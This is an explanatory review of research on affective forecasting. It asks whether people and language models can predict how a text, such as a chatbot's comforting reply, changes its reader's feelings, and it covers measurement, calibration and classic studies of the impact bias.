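# Can Language Models Predict the Emotional Impact of Their Own Outputs?

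## What it means to predict the emotional impact of a text

The emotional impact of a text is the difference it makes to how its reader feels, compared with reading something else or nothing at all. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people predict their own feelings, which they call affective forecasting. The subject now has practical importance because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write to people who are upset. Developers also use these models to estimate how upsetting a text would be, because nobody can survey the readers of every reply. The accuracy of these estimates depends a lot on what is being estimated, and researchers have estimated several different things.

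Suppose a user tells a chatbot late one evening that a close friend has left her message unanswered for two days and must be tired of her. The chatbot replies that waiting like this hurts and that two days of silence could have several explanations, and it asks what else she knows about her friend's week. Someone who sets out to predict the emotional effect of this reply could have any of these in mind:

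- the emotion the reply expresses (warmth, perhaps some concern);
- the emotion observers see in it, which might be "caring" to one rater and "condescending" to another;
- how the user feels just after reading it;
- how far that differs from how she felt just before;
- how she is doing some weeks later.

Labelling the emotion in a reply is easier than asking the user how she felt, but it is not a substitute. Even the emotion a writer expresses and the emotion readers perceive can differ. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 people, who labelled the emotion they had expressed in each. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers per post tried to identify the author's label. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, individual readers averaged .47 against the author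 but .57 against one another. For joy, the figures were .58 and .82. Readers can therefore agree with each other and still misidentify the author's emotion. Taking a majority vote among the three raised the score against the author's label only to .48. A model that the researchers trained on the remaining posts did about as well as the readers, at .51. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports the same kind of mismatch for both human annotators and language models, and gives the example of a sentence about getting a cup of coffee, whose emotion depends on who wrote it and when.

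Those results concern the author's emotion, which can differ from the reader's. Fewer datasets record what the reader feels. *EmoBank* (2022) has separate ratings of the writer's and the reader's emotion for about 10,000 English sentences. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which covers literary narrative, treats a reader's successive ratings during one sitting as a trajectory, since a feeling can change a lot between the first line and the last.

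Observers' labels also transfer poorly to people's reports of their own feelings. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) compared speakers' own reports with predictions from models trained on observers' labels and from general language models. Agreement was around .3 for how pleasant the feeling was and close to zero for how activated the speaker felt. The coefficient used reaches 1 only when two sets of ratings match in size as well as order. In samples that were personally significant to the speaker, agreement on pleasantness rose to between .6 and .8. That is encouraging for conversations about real troubles, but recognizing how a speaker feels now is a different task from predicting how a reply will change that feeling.

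A reader's feelings depend partly on things outside the text. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which recipients felt more heard when they believed a human had written the response. A rater who looks only at the words can't detect this effect.

### Impact as a difference between two conditions

Suppose a user rates her distress at 3 out of 5 after reading a model's reply. The reply helped if she would have been at 4 without it, and made things worse if she would have been at 2. Her rating is 3 in both cases, so a rating taken only after reading doesn't measure the reply's emotional impact.

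Let $Y_i(t)$ be how reader $i$ feels after text $t$, and $Y_i(c)$ how the same reader would have felt at that moment under a comparison condition $c$, such as a neutral text or no text. The emotional impact on that reader is $Y_i(t) - Y_i(c)$. Nobody can observe both terms for one person at one moment, so researchers randomly assign people to $t$ or $c$ and subtract the mean of the $c$ group from the mean of the $t$ group. This estimates the average impact across readers. Differences between readers in that impact (effect heterogeneity) are harder to estimate, because this method compares only group means.

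Comparing users' answers about how they feel before and after a conversation can mislead, partly because people tend to write to a chatbot at a bad moment, and bad moments pass. Repeated questions can shift answers too. Chilver, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Impact of Variations in Administration*, gave 327 Australian adults two versions of the Kessler Psychological Distress Scale (K10), one about the past 30 days and one about the past 7, with roughly seven minutes of unrelated questions in between. People who answered the 30-day version second scored 2.8 points lower on it than people who answered it first, on a scale from 10 to 50, though they received no treatment between the two versions. The 7-day version showed no such drop, and neither did a second group that answered two 30-day versions. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*,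 describe a broader pattern called initial elevation, in which people report more negative states at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason.

Separating a text's emotional effect from other causes is harder over weeks. In *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users*, the mean distress score of 101 young app users who began with elevated distress fell from 23.7 to 17.6 within a month. That is a large fall, but the study had no comparison group. People selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway, and other events during the month could also have reduced their distress.

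Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, use a design close to what the opening example needs, and one of their four scenarios is an unanswered message. They had 389 adults imagine one scenario, rate their negative affect, read one AI-drafted reply and rate themselves again. Each person was randomly assigned a reply that was neutral information, empathetic, a set of questions about the evidence for the negative thought, or a combination. The empathetic reply reduced negative affect more, while the questioning reply did more to prompt people to rethink the situation, so which reply worked better depends on the outcome chosen. The study is limited here because the distress was imagined and the researchers edited the drafts, so the replies were not raw model output.

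Whether a text appears to raise or lower an emotion can depend on what it is compared with. Spangenberger, Reuth and colleagues (2026), in *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes in education*, randomly assigned trainee teachers in Germany to a text or to one of two chatbots on the same subject. Both chatbots spoke as a rainforest tree but had different personalities. Mean distress afterwards was 1.90 with the first chatbot, 1.40 with the second and 1.52 with the text. The first chatbot raised distress by 0.38 compared with the text and by 0.50 compared with the second chatbot. The text appears to lower distress slightly when compared with the first chatbot and to raise it slightly when compared with the second.

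### Valence, arousal and distress

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its position on two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *Timeless* describes arousal as running from sleepy to activated. Anger and joy can be equally high in arousal but opposite in valence. Researchers commonly measure both dimensions with the Self-Assessment Manikin. *The Chieti Affective Action Videos database* uses a nine-point version, in which respondents pick a point along a row of drawn figures, once for valence and once for arousal.

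Distress is a looser term. It always implies negative valence, but arousal can be high or low. The K10 distress scale has items on feeling nervous and restless as well as tired out, hopeless and depressed, so an agitated person and an exhausted one can get the same total score. The scale is useful for screening populations but poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single chatbot reply, because its questions cover the past 30 days and one reply can hardly change the answers.

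Self-report is the most direct way to measure emotional impact, and its main weakness is that the answer depends on when and how people are asked. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people predict each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. Their predictions of negative affect were 5.7 points too high compared with ratings they gave at random moments during that day, but the same predictions showed no significant error compared with their end-of-day summaries.

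Physiological signals such as heart rate and skin conductance don't depend on how people use a rating scale, but they track feelings only loosely. In *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that followed people second by second, mostly while they watched films. Across the US studies, felt emotion correlated on average .49 with visible behaviour such as facial expression, but only .28 with physiology. These are averages of absolute values, which if anything makes both correlations look stronger. In the one study that reported the range for physiology, individual correlations ran from −.95 to .99. Bodily signals also seem to track arousal better than valence. Both amusement and anxiety can come with a stronger cardiovascular response, so a faster pulse after reading the chatbot's reply could mean relief or alarm.

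Later behaviour is often what people ultimately care about, such as whether the user sleeps, writes to her friend again or comes back to the chatbot. But it has too many causes to be easy to interpret. A user who closes the window may feel better or brushed off. Behaviour can also conflict with ratings, as in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. For one reply, the best standard available is probably a self-report within a minute or two of reading, compared with reports from a randomised comparison group, though this doesn't measure effects over the following weeks.

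### Ranking, size and telling readers apart

A forecast can be good in one respect and useless in another. Suppose the second column below shows how much each of four texts raises readers' distress relative to a neutral text, and the third shows how much a forecaster predicted it would.

| Text | Measured rise | Predicted rise | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
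| C | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The forecaster ranks the texts perfectly, with a correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rises. But correlation ignores the units, so it doesn't reflect errors in the size of the predictions. The forecaster overpredicts the rise by an average of 0.75 points, three times the true average effect.

The other half of the problem with size is measured by the calibration slope, which is $b$ in the line $\text{measured} = a + b \times \text{predicted}$. It is the average rise in measured reactions for each one-unit rise in predictions. Here $b$ is 0.25 and $a$ is zero. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, so the forecaster exaggerates the differences between texts. This pattern is familiar in medical statistics. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* found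 slopes below 1 for all four COVID-19 models it tested, the lowest being 0.37. Low predicted risks were too low and high ones were too high.

Slope and average error are separate quantities. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing such models, gives an ideal value of 1 for the slope and 0 for the average error. A forecaster who predicted 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15 for the four texts would have a perfect correlation, a perfect slope and the same average overprediction of 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each prediction would correct this forecaster's errors, whereas the other forecaster's predictions need to be divided by four. Stevens and Poppe, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, warn for this reason against treating the slope as a measure of overall calibration.

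Whether a forecast must get the size of an effect right depends on how it is used. A developer who wants the gentlest of four drafts needs only the correct ranking. But a developer who blocks every reply that would raise distress by more than 0.35 points needs accurate sizes, and would block all four texts based on the forecasts in the table, even though only D exceeds that threshold.

In any real study, the measured column is an estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and 100 people read each text, the standard error of the difference between two texts is about 0.14 points, which is larger than the true gap between neighbours in the table. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore often seem to put neighbouring texts in the wrong order.

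These numbers are all averages over readers, so a forecaster can get every one right without predicting which readers will be affected most. If Text D raises average distress by 0.4, it might raise every reader's by 0.4, or half the readers' by 0.8 and the other half's not at all. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the psychologist Samuel Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive test than they had expected. To decide whom to offer a counsellor, the clinic needs to know who will take the news worst, which the average doesn't show. The clients' forecasts can still rank them correctly even if every forecast is too gloomy.

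A forecaster can predict how people will feel after reading a text without knowing how the text affects them. In data from Moeck and colleagues, people who forecast 10 points more negative affect than others later reported about 8 points more, but on days when a person forecast 10 points more than was usual for them, they reported only about 2.5 points more. Much of the accuracy in predicting differences between people comes from knowing who generally feels bad. Similarly, someone could predict quite well which users will be distressed after a chatbot's reply just by knowing who was distressed before it. To show that they can predict impact, forecasters have to predict how a text's effect, measured against a comparison condition, differs between readers.

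### Who makes the forecast

The reader knows the most about her own mood and about the friend who hasn't answered. But she can't predict how the exact wording of a reply will affect her, because she would have to read it first, and by then she has reacted. She can predict her response to a kind of message or event, though people making such predictions often expect stronger or longer-lasting feelings than they then have (the impact bias). The writer knows what effect the reply was meant to have, which may differ from the effect it has.

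Annotators, the people who label text for researchers, usually see the words without the history behind them. A shared background can make up for some of that. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* found that annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. An expert such as a clinician has seen many people in similar trouble but still has to guess about any particular person.

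A language model works from the text and whatever else the prompt contains, so the wording of the prompt is important. If asked how distressing a reply is, the model may rate the emotion in the words, the reader's likely state, or the change the reply makes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. When a chatbot estimates how its own reply will affect the user, it may have no more information than a different model given the same conversation.

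## How people forecast their own feelings

People usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, and they usually overestimate both. This error is called the impact bias. Researchers first called it the durability bias because they mainly studied how long feelings last. Most of the evidence comes from events such as breakups, elections and football games, though one early experiment used a newspaper story.

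### The classic studies

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) begins with three field studies in Texas in which people rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

The first study drew on 532 psychology students. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared their answers with the current happiness of students who had broken up within the past two months. Students without a partner made the equivalent prediction about starting a relationship. In the second study, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the years after getting or missing tenure, and former assistant professors who had already received their tenure decision reported how happy they were. In the third, 57 voters leaving a polling station in 1994 predicted how they would feel a month after their candidate for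 governor won or lost. The researchers reached 25 of them by telephone a month later.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Missing tenure (first five years) | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Preferred candidate loses | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| New relationship | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Getting tenure (first five years) | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Preferred candidate wins | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People expected the bad events to leave them 1.3 to 1.5 points less happy than others (or they themselves) actually were afterward. The errors for good events were smaller and less consistent. The pooled effect size across the three studies was a correlation of about .4 for bad events and at most .12 for good ones.

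Each study has an obvious weakness. Students who have never had a breakup may be the ones who would take it worst, and only seven of the professors had missed tenure within the previous five years. The election study avoids the first problem by following the same people, but it is small and lost more than half of them. Still, the errors for bad events are similar in size across different designs, which is harder to explain by the flaws of any one study.

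### Why people overpredict

One proposed cause is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much other events will affect our thoughts and feelings. If focalism is a cause, reminding people of what else will be happening in their lives should make their forecasts more moderate.

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 27 football fans at the University of Virginia to predict, two months ahead, how happy they would be after a particular game. A randomly chosen group first estimated how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and studying two days after the game. Virginia won. On a nine-point scale, fans who hadn't done this exercise had predicted they would be 1.4 points happier the day after the game than when they made the forecast, but they were 0.1 points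 less happy. Fans who had done it predicted a rise of only 0.1 points and were 0.5 points less happy. The difference between the two groups' errors was only marginally significant (p = .10), which is unsurprising with 27 people, but the exercise also moderated forecasts in three larger experiments. In a separate sample, students listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

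The exercise might make people realise that other activities will take their mind off the game, or it might make them expect the feelings those activities cause to cancel out their feelings about the game. To separate these explanations, Wilson and colleagues asked students to imagine a space accident that killed several astronauts. Thinking beforehand about neutral activities such as cooking moderated the students' forecasts about as much as thinking about a mixture of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral ones, which favours the explanation that people expect to be distracted.

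Focalism can't easily explain errors about the next few minutes, when people still have the event in mind. Gilbert and colleagues propose immune neglect as an explanation for these errors. After a setback, people feel better by reinterpreting what happened (the job was dull anyway, the interviewer was a fool), but they overlook this coping when forecasting their feelings. The researchers tested this idea by varying how easily people could explain a setback away. If forecasters took their own coping into account, they would expect to recover faster when the setback was easier to explain away.

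In one experiment, female students answered interview questions for a $25 job. Some believed that one business student would decide, using questions with little relevance to the job. Others believed that a panel of three would decide, using relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three agreed. Everyone then received a rejection letter. The 39 students who had made forecasts had expected their happiness to fall by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, both immediately and ten minutes later, whoever decided. It initially fell by 0.7 points among those rejected by the panel and 0.4 among those rejected by one student. Ten minutes later, it was 1.3 points below its starting level in the panel group and back to that level in the other group.

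The students missed a difference between the two rejections. But most of the overprediction already appeared in their first ratings, before they had much time to cope, so immune neglect explains the missed difference better than it explains the overprediction as a whole.

The newspaper experiment has a similar design and is closer to reading a chatbot's reply. Twenty-nine women read a made-up article about an infant who suffocated when his playpen collapsed. In one version the parents and babysitter had been careless, and in the other they had taken every precaution. Gilbert and colleagues expected the careless version to upset readers less, because blaming somebody helps people keep believing that the world is fair. Another 114 women read only summaries and predicted that reading the full article would raise their fear and worry by 2.2 points on a nine-point scale for the careless version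 and 2.4 for the careful one. Among the women who read the articles, the rises were 0.1 and 1.3.

These forecasts were much too high on average and much too similar. It is less clear that blame caused the difference between the articles, because the careless version also described the child as severely brain-damaged, with only two or three years to live, which could have changed readers' reactions regardless of blame. The difference was also only just significant, with 16 readers of one version and 13 of the other.

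Memory may add to the problem. Christophe and Hansenne (2021) point out in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* that people base forecasts partly on memories of similar events. Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, cite research on films and medical procedures in which people's overall judgement of an experience depended heavily on its most intense moment and hardly at all on how long it lasted. Someone who remembers the worst evening of her last breakup will probably predict another like it. That research is about judging the past, so it supports this explanation of forecasting errors only indirectly. The explanation also fits a meta-analysis cited by Christophe and Hansenne, in which forecasts were no more accurate for familiar events than for unfamiliar ones.

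### Whether the questions create the error

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers measure it. In a typical study, people imagine that a candidate has won an election and predict how happy they will feel in general. After the election, on an ordinary day, they rate how happy they feel in general, and nobody mentions the election. Forecasters have just pictured the result, so they may take the first question to mean "how will I feel about the result?" Both answers could then be correct and still differ a lot.

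This differs from focalism, in which a person understands the question but gets the answer wrong. Here the person answers a different question. To show that the two kinds of feeling can differ, Levine and colleagues describe a diary study from 2001. A few months after the September 11 attacks, participants' reports of their emotions during the day were no different from those before the attacks, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks themselves.

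Levine and colleagues tested their objection around the 2008 US presidential election, with 394 students who preferred one of the candidates. Three weeks before the election, some students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and others predicted how happy they would feel about the result. After the election, the researchers randomly assigned them again to one of the two questions. Students predicted their feelings about the result accurately, but overpredicted when both questions were about their feelings in general. The researchers found the same pattern with exam grades. Most of the people they asked had indeed understood the general question as being about the event, and making the question clearer reduced the overprediction but didn't remove it.

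Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They mainly criticized a meta-analysis that Levine's group had published along with the experiments. They argued that it left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. The effect of these disagreements is clearest in the seven studies that asked people about the event itself straight after it happened. *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports both sides' estimates of the average overprediction in these studies: −0.01 standard deviations for Levine's group and 0.50 for Wilson and Gilbert. With so few studies, a handful of coding decisions can produce either estimate. In both sides' figures, overprediction is largest when researchers ask about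 general feelings after a delay.

Older evidence also counts against the objection. In a study of the 1996 presidential election that Wilson and colleagues describe, the researchers reminded voters of the election before asking how happy they were, and voters had still overpredicted its effect on their happiness. The rejected job applicants are also hard to explain on Levine's account, since they had hardly had time to forget the rejection.

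The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In the original newspaper experiment, readers first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the story was, then rated their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert considered that rating immediate. Levine's group did not, so they ran a similar experiment with 365 people. Forecasters, who had read a summary, predicted an average of 4.9 on a nine-point scale of how bad they would feel. People who rated their feelings right after reading the article averaged 4.3. Those who first answered the two questions averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9.

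Levine's group concluded that the forecasts were about right for the moment after reading. That is a little generous, because the gap of 0.6 points was in the usual direction and was significant before a correction for multiple comparisons, though not after. The larger result is how quickly the feeling faded. Forecasts for only two minutes later were off by 2 points.

Asking the same question before and after an event doesn't always remove the error either. Christophe and Hansenne had 295 people in Belgium choose a personal event due in four weeks and almost certain to happen, such as a grandson's first birthday or giving relatives a bad diagnosis. Participants predicted how they would feel about the event, then reported how they felt afterward, both on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good). On average they predicted 7.0 and reported 7.5. The gap was larger for bad events,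 which felt less bad than people had expected. Half a point is a small error compared with those in the classic studies. Question wording probably explains a good part of the impact bias in the older research, but not all of it.

### Accurate forecasts and forecasts that are too low

The good events in that study also felt better than people had predicted, which is the opposite of the impact bias. Patel and Urry (2024) found many such exceptions in their review of recent research, *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*. People running a race, for example, overpredicted their nervousness and frustration and underpredicted their confidence and pride. They also overpredicted their arousal, but their forecasts of valence showed no significant error. In another set of experiments, people overpredicted regret, guilt and fear, while their forecasts of anger were accurate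 in one experiment and too high in the next.

How well people forecast distress can depend on which unpleasant emotion the researcher asks about, so one general statement about distress can be misleading. The studies differ in too many other ways for Patel and Urry to conclude that some emotions are systematically easier to forecast. They also found very little research on calm and contentment, which are among the feelings a comforting message is supposed to produce.

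Forecasts look better when researchers test whether people can tell which events will make them happier than other events. Christophe and Hansenne describe a meta-analysis in which people were reasonably good at this but poor at predicting exactly how strong their feelings would be. In their own data, predicted and reported feelings were also strongly correlated. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because anyone who can tell good news from bad will produce a high correlation in a sample that mixes birthdays with bad diagnoses.

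*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) reports a meta-analysis that compared forecasts for life-changing events, such as a serious illness, with forecasts for ordinary ones, such as a football game. People mispredicted their happiness in both cases. Their errors were no larger for the life-changing events, although one might expect people to forecast less accurately when an event is unlike anything they have lived through.

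Accuracy also depends on which feature of a feeling people forecast. Carlson and colleagues followed 178 medical students who were waiting to learn which hospital programme would train them. The students predicted how intensely happy they would feel one evening the following week, how often they would feel happy that day and how much of the day they would spend in a happy mood. They predicted intensity more accurately than frequency or duration, as did voters in a separate election study. In earlier experiments with exam grades, an election and losses of money in a laboratory task, people forecast intensity accurately but overestimated frequency.

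Carlson and colleagues suggest that this is because people picture the central part of an event when they forecast a feeling, and also focus on that part when the feeling is strongest. How often the feeling returns depends on everything else that happens that day. This explanation is plausible, but the study of medical students doesn't fully isolate it. The study's questions about intensity and frequency referred to the programme, while its question about duration referred to overall mood. Some of the difference between intensity and duration could therefore come from the same mismatch that Levine's group had criticised in older studies.

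### From life events to brief texts

Focalism probably matters less when people forecast how they will feel right after reading, because a user who has just finished a chatbot's reply is still thinking about it. The repeated newspaper experiment suggests that people can forecast their feelings at that moment fairly well. It also suggests that they will overestimate how strongly they will feel a few minutes later. But the newspaper article was about a stranger's child, and a reply about the user's own friend may stay on her mind longer, especially if she keeps rereading it.

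Gilbert and colleagues assume that people start coping only once something hurts enough. *Affective forecasting*, a report from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, lists a related finding that intense feelings can fade faster than mild ones. A slightly dismissive reply could therefore bother a reader for longer than an openly rude one, which few forecasters would expect.

The writer being a machine may also matter. In another experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, students received an unflattering personality assessment and rated their happiness about five minutes later. Among students with a high opinion of themselves, those who believed a computer program had made the assessment averaged 5.3 out of 7, while those who believed two clinicians had made it averaged 3.8. Forecasters didn't anticipate that the computer's assessment would be easier to dismiss. This comparison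 included only 18 people, and in 1998 they had little reason to respect a program's opinion of their personality. People who confide in a chatbot may find its opinion harder to dismiss.

In one important way, the forecasts in the life-event studies are also easier than forecasting a reaction to a text, because everyone knows that losing a job is bad and winning a game is good. If a chatbot responds to a worried user by asking what else she knows about her friend's week, she could find the question caring or evasive, so people could be wrong even about whether her reaction will be positive or negative.

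## How well people predict others' reactions to messages

People often misjudge how others will feel about their messages, and the direction of the error depends on the message. People who write thank-you letters usually underestimate how much pleasure the letters will give, while people who boast overestimate how happy listeners will be about it. In the best studies, the writer of a message predicts how the reader will feel, and the reader then answers the same question on the same scale. This avoids most of the mismatch between questions that Levine's group blamed for part of the impact bias.

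### Thanks, compliments and comfort

In *Undervaluing Gratitude*, Kumar and Epley (2018) had 107 business students write and send a gratitude letter to someone who had touched their lives. The students predicted how the letter would make its recipient feel, from −5 (much more negative than normal) to 5 (much more positive than normal). They predicted 3.1 on average, and the 80 recipients who replied reported 4.1. The students also expected recipients to feel more awkward than they reported feeling.

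The study had no comparison group, so it relied on recipients' own judgments of how the letter affected them, and some may have felt obliged to be enthusiastic about a heartfelt letter. Selective replies are a less likely explanation for the gap, because 87% of the people the researchers contacted answered, and writers had made similar predictions for those who didn't. The recipients' average rating was close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a larger gap.

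The finding has held up well. *A Prosociality Paradox* (Epley, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) combines two of the original experiments with 17 later replications, for a total of 634 pairs of writers and recipients. Writers underestimated how positive recipients' mood would be in all 19, with an overall effect size (d) of 0.63, where 0.8 counts as large. Some of the replications were very small, with as few as 11 recipients, but chance is unlikely to produce the same direction 19 times.

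Writers were also poor at predicting which recipients would be most pleased. In the first experiment, the correlation between predicted and reported mood was below .2 and not significantly different from zero. This may be partly because nearly everyone liked their letter, so their reactions differed little. In a second experiment, with a wider range of recipients, the correlations for mood, awkwardness and two kinds of surprise ranged from .14 to .44.

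People make similar errors with compliments. Zhao and Epley (2021), in *Insufficiently complimentary?*, report nine experiments, including one with couples visiting a Chicago tourist attraction. One partner wrote three compliments and predicted how the other would feel on reading them. The couples had known each other for ten years on average, but the writers expected their partners to feel less positive and more awkward than the partners actually did. Boothby and Bohns (2020), in *Why a Simple Act of Kindness Is Not as Simple*, also found that people underestimate how good a compliment makes its recipient feel, and Epley and colleagues cite their work as evidence that this happens between strangers.

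In an experiment by Dungan and others, summarised by Epley and colleagues, people wrote a supportive message to someone they knew who was in need. This is the closest human equivalent to a chatbot comforting a user. The writers underestimated how warm and well expressed the recipient would find the message, and how much better it would make the recipient feel, with effect sizes between 0.36 and 0.66. Their largest error was overestimating awkwardness, with an effect size of 0.71.

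Few messages in these studies went wrong, because people were writing kind things to someone they liked. That may matter a lot, because prediction errors can depend on whether an attempt to help succeeds. *Social prediction errors in assisting strangers* compared the feelings that helpers predicted with those of the people seeking help. In a scenario involving a photo, helpers underestimated how grateful the other person would be when the help succeeded, but made no significant error when it failed. Supportive messages can also fail. If the worried user from the opening example finds the chatbot's questions about her friend evasive, we have no reason to expect her to feel better than the writer of such a reply would predict.

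### Honest feedback and disagreement

People who have to say something unwelcome tend to overestimate how much it will hurt. For *You can handle the truth*, Emma Levine and Taya Cohen (2018) ran field and laboratory experiments in which they told people to be honest. Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)* describes three of them. In one, participants were completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In another, they answered difficult personal questions with someone close to them, and in a third, they gave someone close to them negative feedback. Participants found honesty more pleasant than they had expected, and they had also overestimated how negatively listeners would react.

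Much of this evidence is about how the speakers themselves felt, so it only partly tests how well people predict someone else's reaction. All the participants were also talking to people they knew, or choosing how to word things for them. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) reviews several studies in which people overestimated how much the truth would hurt. It adds that honesty works best when delivered in a way that helps the other person take it in, so these findings don't show that blunt criticism is harmless.

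People also underestimate how much others want feedback, according to research by Abi-Esber and others reported in PsyPost's *Psychologists conducted several experiments on giving and receiving feedback*. They estimated this correctly for problems such as food on someone's face or ripped trousers. People who want feedback may still feel bad after getting it.

People make the same error about their opponents in arguments. In four preregistered studies with 1,707 people in total, reported in *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson found that people on each side of a disagreement overestimated how threatened the other side felt. The researchers attribute this to people's excessive faith that their own view is objective. Someone who thinks she is stating facts may assume that an opponent who rejects them feels threatened by them.

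### Boasting and tone

People who talk about their own successes make the opposite error to people who write thank-you letters. Scopelliti, Loewenstein and Vosgerau (2015), in *You Call It “Self-Exuberance”; I Call It “Bragging”*, asked 154 people to recall either a time they had bragged or a time someone had bragged to them. The braggers rated how their listener had felt, and the listeners rated their own feelings. Braggers overestimated their listeners' happiness and pride and underestimated their annoyance.

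The two groups in this comparison described different occasions, which is a problem because people probably remember their own mildest boasts and other people's worst ones. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which 99 people each wrote a five-fact profile of themselves and predicted how readers would rate it. Then 456 other people rated the profiles. Writers still expected readers to like them more than readers did.

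| Message | Reader's reaction | Scale | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude letter | Better mood than normal | −5 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Gratitude letter | Awkwardness | 0 to 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Boast | Happiness for the boaster | 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Boast | Annoyance | 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Profile | Liking for the writer | 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

The profile experiment also tested whether writers could predict the effect of changing a text. Scopelliti and colleagues told randomly chosen writers to make readers as interested as possible in meeting them. These writers expected readers to like them 0.4 points more than the other writers expected, though this difference was only marginally significant. Readers actually liked them 0.2 points less. The writers foresaw that they would seem more boastful but underestimated how much this would put readers off.

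As with the gratitude letters, writers' predictions of how favorably readers would respond barely correlated with the actual responses. The correlation was .10 for liking and .01 for interest in meeting the writer. Writers were better at predicting how boastful (.37) or successful (.32) they would seem, perhaps because those qualities depend more on what the profile says and less on the reader's taste.

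Errors about tone start earlier, when the reader works out what the writer meant. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) had people send sarcastic or serious statements by e-mail or by voice. Senders expected recipients to identify the tone about 78% of the time with either method. Recipients got about 73% right by voice but only 56% by e-mail, where guessing would have given 50%. The researchers' explanation is that writers "hear" the intended tone while typing and forget that the reader can't. If a reader takes a joke seriously, the writer can mispredict her feelings even if he knows her well.

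### Effects on the public

People tend to think that media messages influence others more than themselves, a pattern W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. *Understanding the Third-Person Perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) pooled 106 studies and found the pattern regardless of the research procedure. The size of the gap depended partly on how desirable the influence would be. People readily believe that violent films or propaganda influence others, but they are more willing to admit being influenced themselves when the message promotes a good cause.

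Most of these studies only ask people to estimate how much a message affects them and how much it affects others. If everybody thinks that everybody else is more affected, some estimates must be wrong, but without measuring the actual effect, researchers can't tell whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. *Right About Others, Wrong About Ourselves?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004) compared people's estimates with actual changes in attitude. People were about right about others but underestimated how much their own attitudes had changed. The third-person effect is therefore weak evidence that people exaggerate the harm a text will do to its readers. Most of the research is also about influence on attitudes and behaviour, not feelings.

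Before running a health advertisement, such as one against smoking, campaign designers often show several drafts to members of the public and ask how convincing each one is. Researchers call these ratings perceived message effectiveness. *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) found an average correlation of .41 between the ratings and measures of actual persuasion, which seems high enough to justify using them to choose a draft.

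In *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), Daniel O'Keefe checked, for 151 pairs of messages, whether the message that people rated as more persuasive was also the one that persuaded more. This was true for 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The two results can both be true, because a correlation across people may be weak evidence of differences between messages. A smoker who already wants to quit will probably rate most anti-smoking advertisements as effective, and will also report a stronger intention to quit afterwards. Ratings and intentions would then be correlated even if every advertisement had the same effect. To choose which message to use, a designer needs a comparison between messages.

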